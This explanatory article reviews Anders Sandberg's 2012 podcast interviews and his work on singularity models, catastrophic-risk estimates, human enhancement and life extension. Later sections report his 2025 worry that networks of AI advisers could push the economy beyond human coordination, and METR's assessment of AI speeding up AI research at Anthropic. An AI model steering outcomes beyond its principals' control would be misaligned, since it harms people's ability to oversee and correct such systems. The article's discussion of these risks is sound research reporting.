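# Anders Sandberg's Interviews on the Singularity 1 on 1 Podcast

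## The two interviews of 2012

Anders Sandberg is a Swedish neuroscientist and futurist who spent most of his career at the University of Oxford, studying how technology might affect people and humanity's chances of survival. In 2012 he appeared twice on Singularity 1 on 1, an interview podcast run by the Toronto-based blogger Nikola Danaylov, on 27 May and 22 July. The two conversations last a little over two hours in total and cover the technological singularity, threats to human survival, altering bodies and minds, extending lives, and copying minds into computers.

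The podcast is named after the technological singularity, a proposed period of extremely fast or unpredictable change that most writers tie to machines more intelligent than people. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He traced the word to John von Neumann, who had talked in the 1950s about ever faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, but he thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

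### The podcast and its host

Danaylov has been interviewing people about the future since 2009, and on his site, Singularity Weblog, he puts the total at over 300 conversations. The show is now called Singularity.FM. He was an outsider to the field. Bulgarian by birth, he moved to Canada in 1998, according to his Indiegogo fundraising page, and took a first degree in political science, philosophy and economics. He became deeply interested in the singularity during a master's in political science at York University, where he wrote a paper on security and machine intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, also drew him to the subject. Danaylov wrote when he later interviewed Kurzweil that he would be neither blogging nor podcasting without the book.

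He also calls himself "Socrates", which can confuse people who find an old episode. In *Why I Call Myself Socrates*, Danaylov (2015) explained that he had not set out to pick the name. People had called him a contrarian and a misfit for as long as he could remember, and the Greek philosopher fitted that description. He also liked that Socrates lived off his followers' generosity instead of selling wisdom. Similarly, the podcast carries no advertising, and Danaylov asks listeners for donations.

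The podcast's guests were not all enthusiasts for the singularity. Before Sandberg's first appearance, Danaylov had interviewed Vinge and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to defeat ageing. He had also interviewed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in an episode titled "The Singularity Is A Religion for Geeks", according to the early episode list on Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast*. The philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who works on copying brains into software, appeared a few months or weeks before Sandberg.

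With each episode Danaylov publishes show notes, a short written summary in which he lists the topics and picks out his favourite quotations.

### Sandberg's route to Oxford

In the notes to the first interview, Danaylov (2012), in *Anders Sandberg*, describes his guest's intellectual journey from science fiction to science and eventually to ethics. About the science fiction stage, he says only that the passion began early. The details of the other two stages are easy to identify from Sandberg's career.

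Sandberg first trained as a scientist, studying computer science, neuroscience and medical engineering and taking his doctorate in computational neuroscience at Stockholm University. Computational neuroscientists build mathematical and software models of nervous systems, and his thesis used neural networks to model human memory. He then spent 2004 and 2005 as science producer of "Se Hjärnan!" ("Behold the Brain!"), an exhibition that toured Sweden until 2007.

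He was already familiar with the more speculative side of the subject. He co-founded the Swedish think tank Eudoxa and chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association for four years, according to his IAI speaker page, *Anders Sandberg*. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits.

The ethics began in earnest in 2006, when he joined the philosophy faculty at Oxford. His first post there, as University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* sets out, was at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, on a European Union project called ENHANCE. The project dealt with human enhancement, which means changing body or mind to improve abilities, as opposed to treating illness. In 2007 he became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. (Some biographies have him at the institute from 2006, which probably runs the two Oxford posts together.)

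The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another Swede, had founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. Its staff worked on disasters that could end civilisation, the future of machine intelligence, and the ethics of altering people. The institute's own list of their many press appearances covers topics as varied as smart drugs, memory editing, the Large Hadron Collider, job losses to automation, whether the universe is a computer simulation, and how to give money to charity. Sandberg worked on unlikely events with very large consequences, the capabilities of future technologies, and the very long-range future, according to Foresight Institute's *Anders Sandberg*.

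By May 2012 Sandberg had published on much of what Danaylov wanted to ask about. He and Bostrom had written a 2008 technical report on whole brain emulation and a 2009 article on the methods and ethics of cognitive enhancement. The University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg* lists both among his selected publications. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and running a software model detailed enough to behave as the original would.

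The institute closed in 2024. Sandberg is now a researcher at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures, part of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He still gives long interviews on the same subjects, including the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* in July 2025.

### "We Are All Amazingly Stupid, But We Can Get Better"

The first interview is episode 59 and runs for about 53 minutes. Danaylov had been meaning to invite Sandberg for some time and did so when a reader, whom he thanks as Shahan, asked him to.

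The host's list of topics starts with Sandberg's life story, followed by his goals for his work and his benchmarks for them. It then covers human enhancement, body modification, and the risks to the first people who try them. Sandberg had already argued for morphological freedom, a proposed right to modify one's own body or to refuse modification. The two men also discussed how to find the right priorities, whether humanity would survive the singularity, and what else might threaten its existence.

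An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. In a later interview, unNatural Selection's *Intelligence Eats Reality*, Sandberg said that an event killing 99% of humanity would be horrible but would not count, since the survivors could recover. A stable worldwide dictatorship might count, even if it killed nobody.

The title of the episode is Danaylov's favourite quotation from it. His second favourite is "The Singularity should not stop us from thinking!" Danaylov does not say what prompted either remark. The first fits what Sandberg says on his IAI speaker page, that people are smart enough to notice their own stupidity, yet stupid enough to find it hard to do anything about it. When the host of unNatural Selection asked him which human limitation technology could most easily overcome, he chose cognitive bias (the systematic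 errors people make in judgement) ahead of ageing. It seems fair to read the title as a remark about everyone's reasoning, including that of experts.

Danaylov enjoyed the conversation and felt they could have talked for much longer. He wrote in the notes that he would try to bring Sandberg back for a more focused conversation about transhumanism, mind uploading and the ethics of both. Mind uploading is the popular name for whole brain emulation meant to transfer a person to a computer.

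### "Embrace Strangeness"

Sandberg returned eight weeks later for episode 64, which lasted about 71 minutes. The second interview covered the planned subjects but was less focused than planned. *Transhumanist Anders Sandberg* (Danaylov, 2012) lists eleven groups of topics, compared with seven for the first interview. With equal time, each group would have had about six and a half minutes.

They started with transhumanism, its ethics and the limits of being human, and at some point discussed the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, the ancient Mesopotamian poem in which a king, shaken by his friend's death, seeks immortality and fails to get it. The next topics listed are overcoming death, improving life, and whether people who expect to live longer become less willing to take risks.

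Several topics concerned conflict, including the possibility of enhancement arms races, in which people or countries feel they must enhance themselves because their rivals are doing it, and the likelihood of armed conflict between transhumanists and neo-Luddites. Neo-Luddites reject much of today's technology and are named after the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.

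Danaylov and Sandberg also discussed the most likely path to enhancement and whether people would enhance themselves individually or together. That led to group minds, in which several minds are linked so closely that they think or act as one. Danaylov calls these "hive-minds" and gives the example of the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs other people into a collective and erases their individuality. The last entry on his list covers both mind uploading and post-humanism, which here concerns beings so altered that "human" may no longer describe them.

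Danaylov chose Sandberg's line "That which does not kill us only makes us stranger" as the quotation of the day. It plays on Nietzsche's maxim that what does not kill me makes me stronger. Danaylov does not present the title's slogan, "Embrace Strangeness," as a quotation, so it may well be his own.

### Dates, copies and gaps in the record

Some podcast directories date these episodes to March 2015 because of a second feed, which republished Danaylov's back catalogue at roughly one episode a day. In that feed, as Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM* reproduces it, the first Sandberg interview is dated 5 March 2015 and the second 11 March. Other guests' interviews were redated too. Danaylov's interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, came out on 5 October 2013 but is dated 9 May 2015 there. The 2012 dates are correct for Sandberg. They appear on Danaylov's own pages, and the Institute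 for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist leanings, had already reposted the first interview by 23 September 2012. IEET's page, *We Are All Amazingly Stupid, But We Can Get Better* (2012), lists the same topics in the same order as Danaylov's notes, which he last edited in 2024, so he has not rewritten that list with hindsight.

Sandberg did not return for a third interview, at least through episode 333, which Singularity.FM had listed by August 2026. The closest episode is 147, with Stuart Armstrong, who wrote a 2013 paper with Sandberg on how intelligent life could spread between galaxies.

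Audio and video of both conversations exist, but no transcript seems to be public. The show notes list subjects that came up and include three lines Danaylov quotes from Sandberg. They don't include what Sandberg argued, how long he spent on each subject, or whether he accepted Danaylov's framing. For example, war between transhumanists and neo-Luddites is listed as a subject, with no indication of whether Sandberg thought such a war likely or silly.

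Some of the framing does look like Danaylov's. He repeatedly used the phrase "our chances of surviving" the singularity in his notes for other guests, including Chalmers, the historian of technology George Dyson and the bioethicist James Hughes, so it was probably one of his standard questions. The war may also have come from him. Less than four weeks before Sandberg's second episode, Danaylov published an interview with Hugo de Garis, a researcher who predicts a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. It would have been natural for Danaylov to try the idea on his next transhumanist guest, though nothing in the notes confirms that he did so for this reason.

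Sandberg's reasoning therefore has to come from his papers and other interviews. In a later conversation with unNatural Selection, he said that his main worry was unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning very capable systems that do not care about people. But that was his view after 2024, when he had watched the technology develop for more than a decade, and it doesn't show how he ranked the dangers when Danaylov asked him in May 2012.

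## The singularity and other threats to human survival

Sandberg's papers from 2008 to 2011 are the best guide to what he probably thought about priorities, the singularity and other threats when these subjects came up in the first interview.

### Nine meanings of one word

Whether people would survive the singularity depends on what it is. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Sandberg listed nine meanings of the term and thought most writers had one of three in mind. Some, like Kurzweil, mean accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster. Others mean a prediction horizon, a point beyond which nobody can foresee what will happen. The rest mean an intelligence explosion. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still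 better one, and so on.

The less common meanings of "singularity" include a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve after which progress slows, and infinite progress in a finite time. Sandberg noted that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. An intelligence explosion might threaten human survival, whereas passing the midpoint of an S-shaped curve would not.

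The line that Danaylov quoted, "The Singularity should not stop us from thinking!", fits best as a response to the idea of the singularity as a prediction horizon, though this is a guess about what Sandberg meant. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, there seems little point in planning for it. Sandberg had already objected to critics who avoid thinking about the subject in another way, by assuming that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical infinity and so dismissing it as unphysical.

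### How growth can reach infinity on paper

Some growth models reach infinity in a finite time. If a stock of knowledge x starts at 1 and grows in proportion to itself, with a growth constant k of 0.02 a year, then dx/dt = kx and x = e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth at about 2% a year. If knowledge also makes researchers more productive, so that growth is proportional to the square of x, then dx/dt = kx² and x = 1/(1 − kt). The denominator reaches zero at year 50, so x grows to infinity as that year approaches.

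| Year | dx/dt = kx | dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite |

The curves look much alike for the first two decades, so past data may not show which kind of growth is under way. Sandberg discussed the general form, dx/dt = gx^φ. If the exponent φ is above 1, x reaches infinity in a finite time, though it may take a while. In the example above, x would reach infinity in year 500 if φ were 1.1.

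No real quantity reaches infinity, because factors missing from the equation start to matter first. Energy and materials run short, and experiments take time. Even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light could expand its territory only in proportion to the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth. When the Future of Life Institute interviewed Sandberg in 2025, he gave more everyday limits. A superintelligence that ordered computers could not make the cargo ship carrying them sail faster. And if humanity used 100 times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat would warm the planet by about one degree, whatever happened to carbon dioxide.

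Economists had tended to rule out models with an exponent above 1 because they produce infinities. Sandberg thought this was a mistake. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take them to mark the point where the theory stops applying. A growth model could likewise describe the present well and fail later, and its infinity might be a sign of a major change to come.

The major change can also be a slowdown. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to the world's population and dated "doomsday" to Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed and stopped following the curve after 1970, and the date has now passed.

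Sandberg was also wary of looking for a singularity in lists of historical turning points, because recent events seem more important than old ones and it is easy to choose events that fit. One author had used only five data points to predict that a series of mental revolutions would converge on 2053. Sandberg had more confidence in the general result that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also expected very fast growth if skilled minds, human or artificial, became cheap to copy. But he found hardly any models of how an intelligence explosion would work, and he considered this perhaps the most important gap in the field.

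### Why a late breakthrough could be more abrupt

Sandberg worked on part of that gap with Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligent machines. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the popular forecast that the falling price of computing should make a computer as powerful as a human brain affordable within a few decades, and that human-level AI should then follow within about twenty years.

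The doubtful step is from hardware to AI. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their conference talk, Sandberg (2010) pointed out that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Perhaps AI depended on a few rare insights that had to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not do what 1,000 people could do in ten.

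The two men then asked how much spare computing power there would be when someone first built a human-level AI. If the software is easy to develop, the first such system will arrive early and use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and any intelligence explosion will have to wait for more hardware. If the software is hard to develop, hardware will keep getting cheaper until someone finds the missing insight, and the discoverers can then immediately run a great many copies, or much faster ones. Shulman and Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang.

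People who are pessimistic about AI software should expect a later, sharper singularity. Sandberg thought this was the more dangerous case because, after decades of disappointment, few people would be prepared, there would be little time to make the machines safe, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to cut corners. He had no easy remedy. One option was to slow hardware improvement, but he asked who would want to do that.

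The argument is neat, and Sandberg called it "maybe not too deep". It treats hardware and software as separate, but the large neural networks that began to succeed in the 2010s needed huge amounts of computing to work at all. Training such a network takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that finishes training one can therefore run many copies on the same machines, so even an early breakthrough could come with an overhang.

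### The 2008 survey of catastrophic risks

Sandberg had also collected other people's estimates of the dangers. In July 2008 he and Bostrom informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers, including:

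| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

The ranking of the risks changes completely with the severity of the outcome. Participants thought a natural pandemic that kills a million people was more likely than not, but they gave pandemics very little chance of causing extinction. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

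Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the medians. They did not state how many people replied. They also suspected several biases, including the tendency to estimate a higher total risk after splitting it into parts. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes presumably also worry about them more than most people do.

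The participants' high ranking of nanotechnology weapons, which would be made by machines that build things atom by atom, is another reason to treat their figures with caution. Sandberg said in 2025 that this kind of nanotechnology had perhaps been dormant for a long while. The participants may have been right about the danger but wrong about the timing, but their figures look more like a record of what worried experts in 2008 than a measurement of the risk.

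### When the calculation may be wrong

For some dangers scientists offer a calculation instead of a guess, and the answer is often reassuringly tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why such answers should reassure people less than they do. A risk report gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, and the full probability is:

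P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall risk, while the case where the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

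Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. The "one in a million" chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to defend. It is only an illustration, since they admitted that we have very little idea what the figure should be in a real case.

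The main real example was particle physics. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An older American collider had raised similar worries, and physicists put its risk from one exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. That calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

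The physicists' safety argument had a flaw. They had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and that the Earth and stars are still here. But nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this five years after the American collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the mistake turned out to be harmless, though the physicists had not known it would be.

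Doubt about an argument could as easily lower a risk estimate as raise it if the estimate is near 50%, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. One objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They advised looking for several independent arguments, so that a mistake in one doesn't undermine the others.

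The method adds little to the AI figures in the survey, because adding one in a million to a 5% risk makes no difference. The problem with those figures is that they came without a detailed argument to check.

### Old ideas and dangerous ones

Sixteen days before Sandberg's first episode, the Canadian science fiction writer Karl Schroeder told Danaylov's listeners that the singularity was old news. In *Karl Schroeder*, Danaylov (2012) quotes him as saying that it "is not the most interesting current idea". Schroeder thought a singularity was possible but improbable, and wanted people to use it as one perspective among several.

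Sandberg would probably not have disputed that the idea is old. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) had traced worries about machines out-reasoning people back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. But an old idea can still be correct, and AI progress since 2012 has made this one much more current than it was when Schroeder dismissed it.

One of his alternatives is the "technological maximum", a stage at which everyone has a perfect model of physics and enough computing power to evolve any possible device, so nobody can invent a machine that others can't copy. This resembles the S-shaped curve on Sandberg's list, where progress slows as useful discoveries run out. The disagreement is then about where the limit of technology lies and how fast people or machines would approach it.

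Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, made a more serious attack in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority. Torres objects that if the future could hold enormous numbers of people, almost any present suffering looks small beside a slightly higher chance of that future. The essay cites a calculation by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that if 100 trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres argues that this reasoning lets rich people excuse themselves from caring about poverty or about any climate change that wouldn't cause extinction. In *Against longtermism*, Torres called the view "quite possibly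 the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but omits the start of the sentence, where Bostrom limits the claim to standard utilitarians. People can also fear extinction without counting future generations at all. Ord and colleagues mentioned the loss of future generations in their collider example, but used only the 6.5 billion people then alive in their calculation. By the same method, the survey's 5% for AI gives 325 million expected deaths. The case for worrying about AI need not rest on minute probabilities either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by noting that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

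Torres also takes humanity's "potential" to mean a particular future of posthumans spread across space. Sandberg finds that sort of future attractive, but in 2025 he said that locking in today's values would be a bad idea, since the Romans, had they done the same, would have locked in a world with little compassion. He made exceptions for cruelty and threats to humanity's existence, which he would rule out permanently if possible.

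The criticism is harder to answer on priorities, because even an enormous disaster doesn't count as existential if the survivors can recover. Anyone who ranks dangers only by the extinction column of his survey will put natural pandemics near the bottom, despite the 60% chance of a million deaths. The survey has two other columns, but researchers in a field organised around extinction will be tempted to ignore them.

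### Sandberg's worries in 2025

In July 2025, Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that it had turned out to be surprisingly easy to give language models a fair bit of human values, because they learn from human writing. When he and his colleagues began thinking about AI safety, they had feared it might be hard to make a machine even understand that humans existed. But researchers had also ended up with huge, opaque neural networks, one of the outcomes the institute in Oxford had hoped to avoid.

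Sandberg thought the next big change would be in reliability, which he distinguished from predictability. A child cannot predict what a good parent will do but can rely on the parent to be kind. He said AI systems were still too unreliable for him to let one book a flight. If a system has a constant chance per hour of going wrong, halving that chance doubles the length of the tasks it can manage.

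There may also be a threshold beyond which reliability improves very quickly. Sandberg took this idea from von Neumann, who wanted to build a large computer out of radio valves that kept failing. Von Neumann's solution was to replace each component with three and use the majority result. If each component fails one time in ten, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each fails one time in a hundred, that drops to 0.03%. Sandberg expected AI to cross a similar threshold within a few years, and found the prospect exhilarating and very scary.

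However, the calculations hold only if the components fail independently. Three copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistake, and voting does not correct it. Ord and colleagues asked for independent arguments for the same reason.

Sandberg's favourite disaster scenario, as he called it, could happen even if AI systems were reliable. Everyone has helpful AI advisers, and companies dismiss managers who ignore them. The advisers increasingly deal with one another. Each serves its owner well, but together they push the economy towards something nobody chose, much as a market can produce a bubble that no trader wants. Sandberg imagined AI companies mining the asteroid belt because the price of nickel had soared, with nobody able to explain why. By then people might find it very hard to coordinate against the system from inside it. He still thought a single all-powerful machine with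 the wrong goal was possible, but considered this kind of coordination failure the greater threat.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Sandberg also said in 2025 that AI companies wanted to automate programming so that software could improve software. There is now some evidence that this has begun. In 2026, staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's staff tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

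The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

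This is the feedback that Good described, at an early stage and with people still involved. It doesn't yet show which growth curve applies. In the exponential example, the growth rate stays at 2% forever, while in the other it rises as knowledge accumulates. A single doubling of the pace could be the start of such a rise, or a one-time step up to a faster but steady rate. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviewed in 2009, found steps of that kind in economic history, with output doubling every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial one. It would take several more increases, each helping to cause the next, to distinguish a continuing rise from a single step. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

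The finding also somewhat weakens Shulman and Sandberg's argument. They expected an early intelligence explosion to grow at first only about as fast as hardware. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so better methods must explain much of it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the researchers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

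## Changing the body and living longer

Nearly all the topics Danaylov lists for the second interview concern changes people might make to themselves, and the list hardly mentions intelligent machines. His favourite line, Sandberg's "That which does not kill us only makes us stranger," is also about such changes. It replaces "stronger" in Nietzsche's maxim with "stranger", so survivors come out different, which may or may not be an improvement. Sandberg also changed "me" to "us", so the line can describe a whole species.

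The joke fits a distinction Sandberg draws in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* between changes that increase an ability people already have and extensions, which add a new one. (Most writers, including Sandberg elsewhere, call both enhancement.) His example of an extension is Todd Huffman, who had a magnet put in his fingertip to feel magnetic fields. Huffman expected to sense ordinary magnets but was more sensitive to motors and live cables.

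Sandberg told the philosopher Antonio Diéguez in 2015 that being human is "likely not the best possible state of existence" (Sandberg and Diéguez, 2020, *Looking to the future of technology and human being*). His reasoning comes largely from Bostrom. Human life covers a tiny part of all the possible ways of living and thinking, some of the others may be very valuable, and people can't find out which without trying them. That seems right, but some of the others must also be awful, and not everyone who tries one will be able to change back.

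Critics such as the bioethicist Leon Kass fear that people who change themselves would lose their humanity. Sandberg answered Kass at the end of an essay in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), arguing that changing oneself expresses what is human. He told Diéguez that a human essence is hard to define. A narrow definition may exclude some people, as past definitions excluded women and other races, while a broad one, such as the ability to act morally, would probably include posthumans.

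### The case for morphological freedom

Sandberg first argued for a right to make such changes in a talk in Berlin in 2001. In the written version, Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives it from more familiar rights:

1. People have a right to life, so nobody may stop them from surviving.
2. They have a right to seek happiness, since there is little point in a right to live without the chance of a happy life.
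3. Both rights require freedom. People must be able to act to stay alive, and they disagree about what happiness is and how to get it.
4. Life and freedom require a right to one's own body, because anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey.
5. A free person with a right to their own body may change it if their happiness requires this.

The same goes for the brain, since freedom of thought is worth little without freedom of brain activity. The right is only a negative one, meaning that if Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him but nobody has to help him either.

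The fifth step is the weakest. A right to one's body need not include a right to do anything one likes with it, just as the owner of a historic house can keep strangers out but may not be allowed to knock it down. Sandberg relies on freedom to support this step, but that requires deciding where freedom ends. In 2001 he wrote that no social circumstances could justify overriding morphological freedom. By 2015 he accepted that people must understand what they are doing and that the change must not harm the freedom of others. He added that harm is a high threshold in a world where we allow cars.

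Another objection, from the journalist Sarah Sloat in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, is that an absolute freedom could endanger future generations. Sandberg had restricted his argument to informed, consenting adults and set embryos aside as a hard case. That protects his argument, but it also means the right he defends doesn't cover changes people would pass on to their children.

His practical argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of rights. Suppose doctors learn to cure many disabilities, and a health official wants to save money by curing everyone. Some disabled people would be delighted, but others have built their lives and identities around their bodies as they are. Banning forced treatment would not be enough, since the official could still accuse anyone who refused of wasting public money. A right to have a different body would protect those who refuse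 better.

But social pressure can also make people change without any official involvement. Dale Carrico, whose criticism Sandberg discusses in his later chapter, argues that consent is meaningful only if people have trustworthy information, a guaranteed income, healthcare and the like. Sandberg considers this mostly the old dispute between liberals and social democrats over who should pay for what. That is a reasonable answer about money, but it doesn't address social pressure. In 2001 he expected societies that value individuality to resist bandwagons, because some people would refuse a popular change to stand out. This argument may hold for tattoos, but it is less convincing for a drug that lets everyone else in the office work two more hours a day.

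### The people who go first

The risks to early adopters, some of whom were already well known, came up in the first interview. The British engineer Kevin Warwick had a chip implanted in 1998 and felt a sense of loss when it was removed. In 2002 he had his nerves connected directly to a computer. His wife also had an implant, and the two sent nerve signals to each other.

Elizabeth Parrish, who runs the company BioViva, later went much further. She says a clinic outside the US gave her extra genes meant to build muscle and slow ageing. Sandberg points out that even a good result might be due to chance. The treatment was not a scientific experiment, because there was only one patient and nobody to compare her with.

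He thinks such projects can be rational even when they are dangerous. He cares more about whether people take precautions, as Huffman did, and whether they would still go ahead if a doctor offered to do the procedure safely and painlessly. Someone who wants a new sense would accept that offer, unlike someone who wants the pain or the attention. Self-experimenters can also put pressure on their colleagues, since research is often done in teams.

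Sandberg returned to the subject in Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said people were doing too little enhancement and going about it the wrong way, privately and without sharing the results. Nobody even knew whether students who took drugs to improve their thinking got better grades. He wanted society to allow more experiments, as long as researchers could monitor them.

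### Why evolution hasn't done it already

One can get some idea of which experiments are foolish before anyone tries them. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest asking why, if a change would be so good, people have not already evolved that way. Evolution has produced brains far more complex than anything engineers can build, so a pill that claims to improve on its work needs an explanation. They accept three kinds:

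| Why evolution didn't do it | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions have changed | The brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. A hungrier brain was a danger when food was scarce, and would matter much less now. |
| Evolution had other goals | Contraceptives reduce the number of offspring, which is why evolution would not provide them and why people want them. |
| Evolution couldn't do it | No organism seems able to make diamond, so nobody has diamond tooth enamel. |

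Evolution can also get stuck with a result that isn't the best one. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Ideally, everyone in a malarial region would have exactly one copy, but when both parents have one, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting two. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that genetic screening could solve this problem, which natural selection can't.

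If none of the three answers fits, they advise caution. Stimulants that reduce the need for sleep are an example. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely do with less of it, but it has other functions that scientists don't fully understand. Similarly, a strain of mice with improved memory was also more sensitive to pain.

Critics have objected that evolution is not nearly as good an engineer as this test assumes. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution only makes the test too strict, so it will reject some good ideas but its approvals will be safer. This is a good reply, but it is easy to invent a plausible story about life on the savannah, and an enthusiast for a new drug can probably find one that lets the drug pass the test. Bostrom and colleagues do say that the test should supplement clinical trials and not replace them.

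### Longer lives and caution

Longer life would probably pass the test. Few of our ancestors lived long enough to die of old age, so there was little evolutionary pressure to prevent it, and natural selection depends more on offspring than on how long anyone enjoys life.

Gilgamesh obtains a plant that restores youth, but a snake steals it while he bathes. A common reading is that people should accept death. In the interview with Diéguez, Sandberg calls such views "apologist", whether religious or existentialist. He argues for slowing ageing mostly with numbers. In 2018 he said that about 100,000 people died of age-related conditions every day, and that treating ageing itself would probably be more effective than treating cancer, diabetes and dementia separately. Researchers had already made worms live several times longer, but turning such results into medicine was much harder, and he admitted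 to Diéguez that progress was far slower than transhumanists had expected.

He also accepted that new people could enjoy life just as much as the old ones they replaced, but decades of skill and experience would be lost. Still, he put threats to humanity's survival ahead of life extension.

The second interview also dealt with whether people who expect to live longer take fewer risks. Suppose that nobody ages and everyone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, from accidents and the like. The average remaining life is then 2,000 years, though half of all people would die within about 1,400. Now someone considers an activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death:

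- With 2,000 years left on average, it costs 0.2 years, or **73 days**.
- With 50 years left, it costs 0.005 years, or **about 2 days**.

An ageless person would enjoy the activity no more than people do today, so by this reckoning many things that are worth 2 days of life now would not be worth 73. Caution would also lead to more caution. If people halved their yearly risk, they would double their expected remaining life, and each remaining danger would then take away twice as many days.

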